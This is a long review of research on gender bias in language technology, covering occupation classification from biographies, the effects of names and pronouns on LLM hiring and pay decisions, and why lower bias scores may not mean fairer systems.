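Adding gender-swapped text to the training data reduced the gap to 6.4 points. This is plausible even though the test has no gendered pronouns. If "nurse" appears equally often with "he" and "she" during training, the system is less likely to match it with other words associated with one gender, such as "beautiful".

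Other combinations gave less predictable results. With hard-debiased vectors and swapped text, the WinoBias gap was only 2.1 points, but the gap on the new test was 27.0, larger than before these changes. Dawkins reports a single score for each system, so some of this may be variation between training runs. Even so, a system whose output doesn't depend on the gender of pronouns may still link stereotyped words.

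### The gap in true positive rates

*Bias in Bios* studied a task closer to recruitment. De-Arteaga, Romanov and their colleagues collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. They removed the first sentence of each biography, which named the person's occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest.

They measured bias with the true positive rate, which is the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier correctly assigns to it. For occupation y,

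Gap(y) = TPR(women, y) − TPR(men, y)

A classifier that used only the words in each biography correctly identified 54.5% of female surgeons and 71% of male ones, a gap of −16.5 percentage points. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. Among the surgeons that the classifier identified correctly, their share was

(0.146 × 0.545) / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) ≈ 0.116

or 11.6%. A recruiter who searched for surgeons with this classifier would therefore see a group with even fewer women than the profession.

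This pattern held across most occupations. Women had the lower true positive rate where they were a minority, and men had the lower rate where they were. The researchers then deleted first names, pronouns and titles and trained the classifiers again. These are the correlations between the gap and the share of women in each occupation:

| Classifier | All words | Names, pronouns and titles deleted |
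|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The classifiers remained about as accurate overall. The gaps became smaller, but the correlations don't measure by how much. If three occupations had gaps of −20, 0 and 20 points and an edit halved each one, the correlation would stay the same. So a fall from 0.85 to 0.74 doesn't mean 87% of the bias remained.

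### How much of the gap is left

Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, measured the size of the gaps with the root mean square:

RMS gap = √[ (1/28) Σ Gap(y)² ]

Squaring keeps positive and negative gaps from cancelling out and gives large gaps more weight. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) later used the same measure in *Intervention Lens*, with a classifier built on RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. Both studies compared ordinary biographies with ones stripped of explicit gender indicators. The gaps are in percentage points.

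| Measure | All words | Indicators removed | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMS gap, Romanov and colleagues | 17.3 | 11.1 | 64% |
| Largest gap, Romanov and colleagues | 51.1 | 38.5 | 75% |
| RMS gap, Avitan and colleagues | 14.3 | 11.2 | 79% |

The edit cost little accuracy. In the RoBERTa study, for example, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 85.3%.

Chance differences also add to the RMS gap, so zero isn't a realistic target. The test data was a quarter of the biographies and would include about 350 rappers. If 35 of those were women and the classifier correctly classified 70% of them, the standard error of that rate would be √(0.7 × 0.3 / 35), or about 8 percentage points. Rates for larger occupations would vary much less. If chance alone produced an RMS gap of 3 points, subtracting its square from the square of each of the first study's two scores and then taking square roots would lower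 the share of the gap left after removing names and pronouns only from 64% to 63%.

These results measure the bias that remains after names and pronouns are deleted together, so they can't separate the effect of one from the other. *Bias in Bios* also edited its test data, but it removed first names and swapped pronouns and titles at the same time, so that test has the same limitation. The edit changed 5.5% of predictions for the word-list classifier, 12.2% for averaged word vectors and 4.6% for the neural network. Some of the changes closely matched stereotypes. For example, of the female rappers whom the word-list classifier classified correctly only after the edit, it had previously labelled 14.7% as models.

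A factorial version would need two more training sets, one with only names removed and one with only pronouns removed. The existing studies already cover the sets with both kept and both removed.

Romanov and colleagues tried using names to reduce bias. During training, they penalized the classifier for giving different probabilities to people with different kinds of name, though it never received the names as input. They reasoned that a name's vector reflects gender and ethnicity, so the penalty could reduce both kinds of bias without labels for either.

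At best, the penalty reduced the RMS gap from 17.3 points to 16.5 on biographies with names and pronouns, and from 11.1 to 10.7 on biographies without them. Overfitting was part of the problem. In one version, the gap was 5 points on the training biographies but much larger on new ones. The small benefit therefore shows only that this penalty generalised poorly, and the remaining bias may still be related to names.

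### Is the remaining gap caused by gender cues?

The remaining gap could arise even if the classifier had no way to recognise gender. Suppose it often mistakes children's surgeons for other doctors, and a larger share of female surgeons than of male surgeons treat children. Female surgeons would then have a lower true positive rate. *Bias in Bios* acknowledges that men and women may specialise differently within an occupation, or describe themselves differently. Such a gap would still harm female surgeons, but deleting more gendered words wouldn't fix it.

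There is evidence that gender cues contribute too. A classifier could still identify the gender of 65.5% to 68.2% of subjects after the deletions. Occupation can't explain that result, because the test used equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations. But the result doesn't show that the remaining cues affect predictions of someone's job.

The researchers examined the neural network's attention weights, which indicate how much it draws on each word. A network trained without names and pronouns gave more weight to the word "women" in every occupation than one trained on the full text. It also gave more weight to "wife" and "husband", though the increase was smaller. This pattern would arise if these words carried some of the same information about gender as the names and pronouns.

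The weights also show why deleting words from task data may not be enough. When the researchers ran the network trained without "she" on biographies containing the word, it gave "she" more weight than the other network did. The researchers attribute this to the pretrained word vectors, which already place "she" close to words the network had learned to use.

Attention is only indirect evidence, though. The network gave some weight to "women" even in occupations with little or no gap. A direct test would delete "women" as well, retrain the network, and measure whether the gap shrank.

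The deletion list missed the gendered words "women", "wife" and "husband", so part of the remaining bias may come from an incomplete edit rather than from proxies.

### Proxies after a more thorough edit

Editing a longer list of words still leaves much of the gender information in the text. In *TaCo*, Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023) replaced every first name they could find with "Sam" and used a dictionary to neutralise other gendered words. RoBERTa then identified the gender of 90% of subjects, compared with 99% before the edit.

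The 90% accuracy is much higher than the 68.2% in *Bias in Bios*, but the two tests are not equivalent. Jourdan and colleagues trained a stronger model on far more biographies. They also did not balance the genders within each occupation, so guessing gender from occupation alone would be right 62% of the time. Their list of first names may also have missed some unusual ones. We therefore can't credit all of the 90% to subtle proxies, though the model clearly used information beyond occupation.

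Replacing gendered words with neutral ones can create a new cue to gender. *Wikigender* (2022) replaced gendered nouns in Wikipedia biographies with neutral ones, then predicted each subject's gender from the adjectives and nouns with 62.9% accuracy. Words such as "marriage" and "dancer" were associated with women, and "football", "officer" and "war" with men. But "person", which had replaced both "man" and "woman", was also among the words most associated with women.

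The likely reason is that writers mention gender more often when the subject is a woman. If "woman" appears in 30% of women's biographies and "man" in 10% of men's, replacing both words with "person" preserves that difference in frequency, so "person" still indicates gender.

Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, found a similar problem in German résumés written by language models. They combined 30 anonymous job-seeker profiles with 40 names and had each model write a résumé for all 1,200 combinations. Only the name differed between versions of the same profile. They then deleted the names, neutralised the gendered job titles and trained a simple classifier to recover the gender of the original name. They tested it on profiles it had not seen:

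| Model that wrote the résumés | Gender recovered |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.0% |

The main clue to gender was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which all three models used more often for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini was more likely to use the gendered word "Fachmann". The edit merged "Fachmann" with its female form, "Fachfrau", but left "Fachkraft" as a separate word, so the merged word was still associated with men.

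This experiment isolates the effect of names better than the biography studies do. Real men and women may have different careers, but these résumés came from the same profiles, so the names must have caused the systematic differences in wording, which remained after the names were deleted.

The size of the leak may depend on a few words. The classifier for GPT-4o-mini used only 4.9 words on average, so merging "Fachkraft" with the other two forms might remove much of the leak. The models are also no longer current. Leininger and colleagues caution that recoverable gender is not evidence of discrimination. The cue could affect people only if an employer's software used it.

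### Generating the other gender's biography

Avitan and colleagues avoided word lists by changing gender inside a language model's representation of a biography and turning the result back into text. Their method has three steps:

1. Convert the biography into a single vector.
2. Shift the vector so that vectors for one gender have the same average and spread as those for the other. One version, called MiMiC+, then pushes the vector further towards the target gender.
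3. Use a second model to generate text that matches the new vector.

The differences between the old and new text suggest what the vector had encoded as gender. Names and pronouns changed most, as expected, but other words changed too. When men became women, "maternal" and "domestic" became more common, "hardware" and "enterprise" became rarer, and doctors' titles often changed from "Dr" to "Ms". When women became men, "developer" and "managers" became more common. In one example, a Florida lawyer's biography named no specialism, but the female version generated by MiMiC+ added family law and child custody.

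These words may be proxies for gender, but the method can't show that an occupation classifier uses them. The text generator also caused some of the changes. Even when Avitan and colleagues left the vector unchanged, the generated biography could differ from the original in its numbers, places or phrasing. They used these unshifted biographies as the baseline for their word counts, which corrects for changes the generator makes regardless of gender, but not for errors that appear only after a shift.

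Adding the biographies generated with MiMiC+ to the original training data lowered the RMS gap from 14.27 to 10.59 points, slightly below the 11.22 achieved by removing explicit indicators. Accuracy fell from 86.4% to 85.8%.

The advantage over simple deletion is small. Training only on unshifted biographies lowered the gap to 13.69 points, but also lowered accuracy to 81.5%. The experiment had no classifier trained on the originals plus unshifted copies, so it can't fully separate the effect of changing gender from the effect of adding machine-written text.

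### Recent language models

Newer language models can predict occupations from biographies without task training. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 on a reduced version of the same dataset and found an RMS gap of 28.5 points and an overall accuracy of 72.4%. That gap is larger than those of the older classifiers, but a smaller test set also makes the estimate noisier. The study does not report a comparison with names and pronouns removed, so it can't show how much of the gap depends on them.

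An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, used biographies whose names and pronouns had already been redacted, with 135 women and 135 men from each of the 28 occupations. They inserted each of 470 first names into every biography, left the pronouns redacted, and asked four models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters to predict the occupation.

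Because every name appeared in the same 270 biographies for each occupation, differences in specialism or writing style could not explain the results. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the share of people with a given name who are women and the model's true positive rate was −0.55 for pastors and 0.68 for dietitians. The model recognised pastors more often when they had male names and dietitians more often when they had female names. First names alone can therefore affect predictions. Like the earlier correlations, these figures don't measure the size of the effect.

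One of the biographies also shows how hard it is to remove every gender cue. It described a dietitian who coached clients on nutrition, and its redacted text still mentioned the subject's pregnancy and "becoming a new mom". Llama answered "personal trainer" with the names Duc, Hunter and Dakota, and "dietitian" with Ivory, Laquinta and Bonnie.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have run the full factorial comparison on these biographies with a current model.

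## Do models react differently to a gendered name and a gendered pronoun in a prompt?

Names and pronouns usually shift a model's answers in the same direction, but not always by the same amount. The best evidence comes from a hiring study that tested the two cues separately on the same résumés. Most of the models it tested offered women less pay than men with either cue, and the gap was significant in more models when the prompt stated pronouns. The question in the prompt mattered at least as much as the cue, since the same models were generally more likely to hire women than men when asked about hiring instead of pay.

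### Three versions of the same résumé

An experimenter who wants to separate the two cues can keep a résumé's work history fixed and change only the line that identifies the candidate:

| Version | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Gendered name | Emily | Jacob |
| Neutral name with pronouns | Jordan (she/her) | Jordan (he/him) |
| No name | Candidate A | Candidate A |

The effect of the name is the difference between the model's answers for Emily and Jacob, and the effect of the pronouns is the difference between its answers for the two Jordans. The version with no name, Candidate A, helps show which name causes a gap. If a model suggests $78,000 for Emily and $80,000 for both Jacob and Candidate A, the name "Emily" lowered the suggested salary.

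An advantage of the pronoun comparison is that both candidates are called Jordan, so anything else the name suggests is the same for both. The names Emily and Jacob may differ in more than gender.

### A hiring study that tested both cues

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* used 120 real, anonymised résumés, five from each of 24 fields. One experiment put each of 25 popular male names and 25 popular female names on every résumé. The other used 25 neutral names, such as Jordan and Casey, each followed by "she/her", "he/him" or "they/them". Each experiment gave about 3,000 answers per gender to each of three questions: how qualified the candidate is, from 1 to 10, whether to hire them, and how much to pay them.

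The models tested were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Mistral 7B, and three sizes of LLaMA 2. GPT-4 was tested only in the pronoun experiment because of its cost. Newer models have since replaced them all.

Across all the models, women were about 14% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé. The models also tended to rate women as more qualified, especially when the prompt stated pronouns. But every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less pay on average, whether the prompt used names or pronouns. In the most extreme case, Mistral offered women in consulting 89 cents for every dollar it offered men. Averaged over all fields, the gap was under three cents.

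The table lists the models whose answers differed significantly by gender (p < 0.05) with the basic prompt. It leaves out GPT-4, which was not tested in both experiments.

| Question | Gendered names | Neutral names with pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| Hire? | GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 13B | Gemini, LLaMA 2 13B and 70B |
| How qualified? | Gemini, LLaMA 2 7B | Gemini |
| How much pay? | LLaMA 2 7B and 70B | GPT-3.5, Mistral, LLaMA 2 7B, 13B and 70B |

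Pronouns produced a significant difference in pay in five of the six models, and names did so in two. The study reports that the pay differences for LLaMA 2 7B and Mistral were about twice as large with pronouns as with names. Part of the reason could be that the pronoun comparison has less noise, since the same 25 names appear with every set of pronouns. A stated pronoun may also be a more noticeable cue to gender than a name.

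Counting significant results is only a rough way to compare the cues, though. For GPT-3.5, the pay difference had a p-value of 0.06 with names, just above the threshold, and 0.0004 with pronouns. With 18 tests in each column, about one would be significant by chance. The hiring test for pronouns also seems to cover all three sets of pronouns together, so it isn't quite the same as the one for names.

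The two lists of names may also suggest people of different ages. The gendered names were the most popular baby names of the 2000s, such as Madison and Tyler. The neutral names came from records going back to 1910 and included Marion, Ollie and Tommie. A model might judge a long career differently if the candidate's name suggests someone in their early twenties, so the experiments differ in more than the type of gender cue.

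The models generally rated candidates with "they/them" pronouns as the most qualified, but showed no consistent preference in hiring. LLaMA 2 7B and Mistral offered these candidates less than men, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 13B offered them more. The researchers suggest that the models may not have fully understood the pronouns.

### Choosing between two CVs

Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, asked 22 models to choose between two candidates for the same job, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. Rozado gave each model every pair of CVs twice, swapping the names the second time. Across 70 professions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model favoured women overall.

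The swap makes it possible to estimate how often the name decided the outcome. A model that prefers the same CV both times chooses the woman once and the man once, which leaves the average at 50%. If f is the share of pairs in which the woman wins both times, and m is the share in which the man does, then

share of choices that go to women = ½ + (f − m)/2

A share of 56.9% therefore means that f − m is 13.8 percentage points, so the woman won both times in at least an eighth of the pairs.

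Adding a line that stated each candidate's gender raised the share from 56.9% to 58.9%. Names had therefore already produced most of the preference.

Rozado also tested the effect of adding pronouns to a gendered name. Both candidates had gendered names, and one also had matching pronouns. The models chose the candidate with pronouns 53.0% of the time, and the pronouns helped both men and women. So "(he/him)" after a man's name does more than indicate gender. It might suggest a younger candidate or a particular kind of workplace, for example, but the experiment can't show why the pronouns helped.

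When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" for every man and "Candidate B" for every woman, the models chose A 52.3% of the time. Once each label stood equally often for men and women, the gender gap disappeared. Apart from chance variation, it had to, because nothing in the prompt indicated which candidate represented the woman. The result is a useful check on the procedure, but it doesn't show that anonymising real CVs removes bias, since those can contain proxies for gender.

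The preference for women almost disappeared when the models rated one CV at a time, with women scoring only 0.09 standard deviations higher. Having to choose between two similar CVs probably makes small influences more visible. The order of the candidates had a larger effect than their gender, and the models chose the first one 63.5% of the time.

### Neutral names in marital disagreements

In *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, Levy, Adler and colleagues (2024) tested gendered and neutral names without any pronouns linked to them. They wrote 29 scenarios in which a married couple disagreed, for example about whether to send their children to a private school, and asked 13 models who was right. They used ten women's, ten men's and ten neutral names, and tested each pairing in both orders.

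All 13 models favoured women over people with neutral names, and people with neutral names over men. The bias score B runs from −2 to 2. If a model always chooses one of the two people, B can be converted into how often the favoured group wins:

share of wins = ½ + B/4

For women against men, the scores ranged from 0.218 for LLaMA 2 70B, where women won about 55% of the time, to 1.269 for text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, where they won about 82% of the time. For GPT-4o, women won about 60% of the time against men and 58% against people with neutral names, who won about 55% of the time against men.

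Levy and colleagues asked ten of the models whether each name was male or female. All ten classified every gendered name as expected, but most also classified the majority of neutral names as male. The middle position of the neutral names therefore may not show that a weaker gender cue produces a weaker bias.

GPT-4o classified only three of the ten neutral names as male. If it treated people according to these classifications, its results for neutral names should have been closer to those for women, but they were closer to those for men. Google's Flan-T5 classified nine of the ten as male, yet its results for neutral names were closer to those for women. The neutral names probably differed from the gendered ones in more than gender. They included Onyx, Moss and Jett, while the gendered names came from the 20 most popular for American babies in 2022.

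*How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) found no clear effect from changing the pronouns used with a single gender-neutral name. Fourteen models judged how likeable a person called Alex Wilson seemed. The average score out of 7 was 5.39 with "he/him", 5.28 with "she/her" and 5.32 with "they/them", and the differences were not significant. But the test used only one profile, so it could easily miss a small effect or one that appears only in other situations.

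Mahmud and colleagues also swapped names and pronouns together in six profiles. The original profiles scored 4.22 on average and the swapped versions 4.21. This comparison could not detect a general preference for either gender, because both sets contained equal numbers of men and women. If the models had added half a point for every woman, both averages would have risen by a quarter of a point.

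### Why do studies favour different genders?

The outcome measured seems to explain much of the disagreement. In the hiring study with both cues, the same models, given the same résumés, favoured women for hiring but men for pay, so a change of model or cue cannot explain the difference.

Other salary results support the same conclusion. Keita and colleagues' main experiment changed names, pronouns and descriptive wording all at once. In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, they changed the header (name, honorific and pronouns) independently of descriptions such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women.

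With the descriptions held fixed, a header with a male name and pronouns raised the estimated salary by 1.2% to 1.5% in three of the four models when they played an ordinary recruiter. When they played a senior HR expert, only Llama showed a significant effect (2.0%). Male-coded descriptions raised the estimate by 1.0% to 2.9% in all eight combinations of model and role, so the wording of a profile can matter as much as the name and pronouns. The experiment can't separate the effect of the name from that of the pronouns because the header combines them.

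One possible reason for the difference between hiring and pay is that models treat a salary question partly as a prediction, and text about real salaries would lead them to predict lower pay for women. A hiring question sounds more like a test of fairness, which may lead a model to avoid disadvantaging women. No experiment here tests this explanation directly.

The type of system also matters. In a study described by the University of Washington (2024), systems ranked résumés for more than 500 job listings and preferred male-associated names 52% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time. According to Keita and colleagues, these were embedding models, which turn texts into vectors and can rank résumés by their similarity to a job advertisement. Such models don't answer questions about whom to hire, so training a chatbot to give fair answers would not necessarily affect them.

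*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in Japan, reviews evidence that models often favour women but suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on the task and on gendered language in the job advertisement. The Register's *Open source AI models favor men for hiring, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which most models recommended women for lower-paid jobs than equally qualified men.

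A general preference for women can exist alongside occupational stereotypes. In Rozado's audit, women came out ahead in all 70 professions, though not significantly for carpenters, and their lead tended to be larger in professions with more women (r = 0.48). Averaging across professions would show the preference for women but miss the stereotype, which appears when the professions are compared.

### What else does a name suggest?

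*Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviews the problems with using names to represent gender or race. Andrea and Nicola are usually men's names in Italy but women's names in Germany. Many Chinese names lose their gender association when written in the Latin alphabet. Associations also change over time, and people may choose names that don't follow convention. In one study the paper cites, software that infers gender or race from names had error rates ranging from 4.6% to 86%.

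These problems are most serious when someone uses a name to infer a real person's gender. They are less serious in an audit with invented candidates, where the auditor only needs to know how the model interprets the name. Even then, a difference in how the model responds to "Emily" and "Jacob" isn't necessarily an effect of gender.

Ethnicity could also explain an apparent gender preference in tests that use names. The résumé-ranking systems in the University of Washington study preferred white-associated names 85% of the time and Black-associated names 9% of the time, a wider gap than for gender. If an experimenter's female names were more often white-associated than the male names, the comparison could falsely suggest a preference for women.

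Age is another. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked small models which of two names best fitted sentences such as "_ just celebrated a 45th birthday". Some pairs had the same gender but came from different decades, and others had different genders but came from the same decade. From 300,000 answers, they estimated how several properties of a name affected the odds that a model would choose it:

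| Property of the name | Change in the odds of being chosen |
|---|---|
| Male rather than female | Divided by 1.3 to 2.2 |
| Popular in the 1980s rather than the 2010s | Multiplied by 0.9 to 1.9 |
| More popular | Multiplied by 1.0 to 1.8 |
| More associated with white people | Multiplied by 0.9 to 1.2 |

These figures are the paper's coefficients, all converted to odds in the same way because its text seems to double only some of them. The ranking still depends partly on how the researchers scaled each property. The preference for older names may not be a bias, since several of the sentences describe adults. But it shows that models can infer a likely age from a name, which could distort a hiring audit.

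The evidence about class is less direct. Gautam and colleagues note that people in Germany associate the name Kevin with a lower social class, and Keita and colleagues cite evidence that names also convey education and income. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) acknowledges that its design could not separate a name's social class from its race.

Rarer names can also affect a model because of how it splits text into tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. Models tend to split unfamiliar names into more tokens. Bhetwal and colleagues found that the names their models chose most often did not differ from the average in token length, but Keita and colleagues cite earlier research in which token length did affect results. Bhetwal and colleagues took all their names from lists of the 500 most popular, so their study may have included too few unusual names to show a difference.

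A model might also associate a first name with a famous person, but none of these studies isolates that effect. Adding a random surname, as Rozado did, should weaken that association, though surnames have associations of their own. For example, *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that a surname chosen to suggest a Black American could lead a model to describe someone from Paris.

### Making names a cleaner signal

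Using more names makes it less likely that one unusual name will determine the result. Suppose a model's salary estimates vary between names of the same gender with a standard deviation of τ. With k names per gender, the gap between men and women has a standard error of at least

τ√(2/k)

If τ is $1,000, this error is $632 with five names per gender, $283 with 25 and $135 with 110. Adding more résumés does not reduce the error. The neutral-name experiment avoids this error because it uses the same names with each set of pronouns.

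*AgentFairBench* (2026) used only five names for each combination of race and gender, but repeated the analysis with each name left out in turn. It also gave men and women of the same race the same surnames where possible. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 full names per group, and no name appeared on more than 12 résumés.

Using more names won't help if the two lists differ systematically, so experimenters also need to match the names for frequency, age and ethnicity. The pairing method that Hall Maudslay and colleagues used to swap names in training text matches frequency and strength of gender association. An experimenter could also match the decade in which each name was most popular.

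A placebo test can show whether the matching worked. If swapping Emily for Hannah changes a model's answers as much as swapping Emily for Jacob, gender is a poor explanation for the second change. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) ran a placebo test for individual names in an audit of how models choose physicians and found a significant effect, so specific names carried information beyond their gender and ethnicity.

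Experimenters should also ask the tested model how it interprets each name, as Levy and colleagues did. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* did not measure this, and acknowledges that a small effect could mean the models barely detected the cue. Keita and colleagues found that models can miss cues to ethnicity. Four models recognised their Black, Asian, Arab and Hispanic profiles at least 98.5% of the time, but their white profiles only 8% of the time. When the models failed to recognise a white profile, they usually answered that the ethnicity was unclear.

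Agreement between lists of names can be misleading. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared three lists that shared few names, using prompts that asked for medical, salary or legal advice. They measured how much each list changed the answers relative to a prompt with no name. For names associated with the same race, the changes correlated at about 0.99 across the lists.

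But the changes for Black-associated and white-associated names also correlated at about 0.99, so much of the agreement may come from adding any name at all. The changes for names and for explicit labels such as "User is a Black male" correlated less closely, at about 0.84. Tonneau and colleagues found similar patterns for gender, so an audit that uses only names may not predict how a model responds when someone states their gender.

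### Why a prompt test can't identify the training text

These experiments change the prompt but not the model's training. Levy and colleagues note that they analysed only the models' outputs, and Rozado says it is unknown whether the preference for women comes from pretraining, later training or something else.

The direction of the hiring results makes it especially risky to infer where the bias comes from. The models Rozado tested favoured women for nearly every job, whereas models that simply repeated the associations in ordinary text should favour men for jobs that writers associate with men. Training meant to make chatbots fair could have produced this preference. Consistent with that, in the hiring study that used both cues, telling the models to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion made the gender difference in hiring more statistically significant in five of six models with names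 and six of seven with pronouns.

Levy and colleagues found contrary evidence. In a series of related OpenAI models, the one with explicit safety training favoured women less than its two predecessors did. The models differed in other ways too, so neither result establishes where the preference came from.

Stated pronouns also differ from most pronouns in training text. "Jordan (she/her)" looks more like part of an online profile or email signature than a sentence such as "the nurse said she was tired", so a model may have learned the two uses from different kinds of text.

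## Does a lower bias score mean that gender bias has fallen?

A lower bias score is only weak evidence that a model will treat men and women more equally. The score may have little to do with how people use the model, or it may fall because an edit made the model worse at identifying mothers as female. Even a sound score measures only the effect of particular words, usually English words that cover only two genders.

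### Scores inside a model and unfairness in use

Researchers who edit a corpus and report a lower score on the word embedding association test (WEAT) usually hope that systems built on the new embedding will be fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They made many versions of word2vec and fastText embeddings with more or less gender bias, either by removing selected sentences from the training text or by moving the finished vectors. They then built coreference systems and hate-speech detectors on these embeddings and compared each embedding's WEAT score with the system's performance gap between genders.

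For coreference, the two measures had a moderate positive correlation for word2vec embeddings and no correlation for fastText embeddings. For English hate speech, they had no overall relationship. Among versions made from edited training text, WEAT and the gap in recall (the share of hateful tweets detected) tended to move in opposite directions.

Part of the problem was that the two measures covered different biases. Katô and Miyao (2024) point out in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* that some of the WEAT lists were about maths and literature, while WinoBias is about jobs. When they took the occupations and pronouns for WEAT from WinoBias, they found moderate to strong correlations. Matching the words hardly helped with hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports a similar problem in language models. A score taken inside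 the model was unrelated to bias on a task (r² = 0.025) when the two measurements used different datasets, whereas earlier work had found a strong correlation when both used the same one.

A WEAT score based on pronouns and jobs is therefore reasonable evidence about coreference errors with pronouns and jobs, but the maths–arts scores that Hall Maudslay and colleagues reported are much weaker evidence about how a system would treat a female engineer.

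Research on language models is also divided. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same measures before and after adapting models to a task, and found that bias in a pretrained model can carry over to the adapted model. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reviews the evidence and calls it mixed.

A lower score may not carry over to a task, partly because a system can learn the bias again from the task data. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, trained BERT to predict occupations from biographies without pronouns. Adding random noise to BERT's word vectors before this training barely changed the difference between men and women. Deleting from the biographies 75 words whose vectors were close to "he" or "she" reduced the difference for every occupation. But the random noise did not target gender bias, so the first result doesn't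 show that a better edit to the pretrained model would fail.

Standard tests can also be poor predictors of bias in the text that people ask chatbots to write. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) gave seven models from the Llama 2 and PaLM families two artificial tests, one of them WinoBias, and scored the results in three ways. The researchers then had the models write bedtime stories, descriptions of product users and English exercises about people in 40 occupations, and counted the pronouns.

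Among the three sizes of Llama 2, the 13-billion-parameter model had the least bias on all three scores from the artificial tests. On the longer texts, it had the least bias in two of nine comparisons, while a model picked at random would have the least in three on average. Nine related comparisons among three models can't rule out a weak relationship between the artificial tests and bias in longer texts, but the artificial tests didn't reliably identify the least biased model.

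Newer models can also have a strong association without using it in a decision, although the evidence for this is about social class, not gender. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models with Chilean surnames. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to guess people's background from surnames alone, it rated elite surnames 62 percentage points more likely to indicate high status than common ones. But the surnames made almost no difference when it scored otherwise identical candidates.

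Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and its effect on decisions was 0.20. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be from −0.59 to 0.79. Most of the effects on decisions were also close to zero, so there was little for the associations to predict.

A lower bias score is also harder to interpret when a program acts only on a model's most likely answer. *When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) tested six decision models, which give a probability for each option so that software can choose between them. For children's phrases with no hint of the writer's gender, one model, clef-flash, gave "girl" an average probability of 0.59 compared with "boy". But when its top answer was one of the two, it was "girl" 89% of the time.

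The same effect could hide the fact that an edit has failed. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "he" for every engineer from 0.9 to 0.6. A score based on probabilities would improve greatly, but a program that always picked the most likely answer would still choose "he" every time.

### Different questions give different scores

Changing the subject of a test sentence can change how biased a model appears. In *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles*, Sabir and Sharma (2025) gave the 2019 model GPT-2 XL the sentence "The chef mentioned that the recipe was crafted by ___". The model gave "him" a probability of 0.47 and "her" 0.53, which looks nearly balanced. When they replaced "The chef" with "Someone", the probabilities became 0.35 for "him" and 0.65 for "her".

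The rest of the sentence therefore favoured "her" by itself, perhaps because it mentioned a recipe. Compared with "someone", the word "chef" multiplied the odds of "him" by

(0.47 / 0.53) / (0.35 / 0.65) ≈ 1.65

A test that used only the first sentence would count "chef" as almost neutral, even though it made "him" more likely. Adding a version of each sentence with "someone" in place of the occupation would help separate the effect of the occupation from that of the rest of the sentence.

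The results also depend on the available answers and the wording of the question. When Havinga's test allowed only "girl", "boy" or "non-binary", clef-flash chose "girl" for 85% of the phrases with no gender cue. When the test also offered "can't tell", the model chose that every time. Another model, Jev, answered "non-binary" 60% of the time when asked to imagine the writer, but only 33% of the time when asked who had most likely written the phrase.

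Even established benchmarks can rank the same models differently. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) compared the gender questions in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs on BERT, two related models and several debiased versions, including some trained with counterfactual data augmentation. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks was only 0.325, which was not statistically significant.

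Some questions were faulty. One item in StereoSet, for example, compared a young grandfather with an old one, which tests a stereotype about age rather than gender. Correcting or removing such items raised the correlation to 0.447. StereoSet has more items about personality, such as whether men are brutes, while CrowS-Pairs has more about behaviour, such as who washes the dishes. Balancing the kinds of stereotype raised the correlation to 0.667.

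An edit that weakened only some stereotypes could therefore improve a model's score on one benchmark but not the other. This might explain why the neutral words that Thakur and colleagues used improved the CrowS-Pairs score but not the StereoSet score, although the difference is so small that it could also be due to chance.

### When a model forgets that a sister is female

A model should link "sister" with "she", because a sister is female by definition. The link between "nurse" and "she" is a stereotype. An edit might weaken both links, but a test that includes only nurses would count the result as a success.

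In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) built a benchmark that measures the two links separately. A factual prompt might be "The sister is nice, isn't ___", and the matching stereotyped prompt "The nurse is nice, isn't ___". Other prompts ask for a person's gender, name or family role. Veloso and Schütze used 6,992 of the benchmark's 91,490 examples to study Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 7B.

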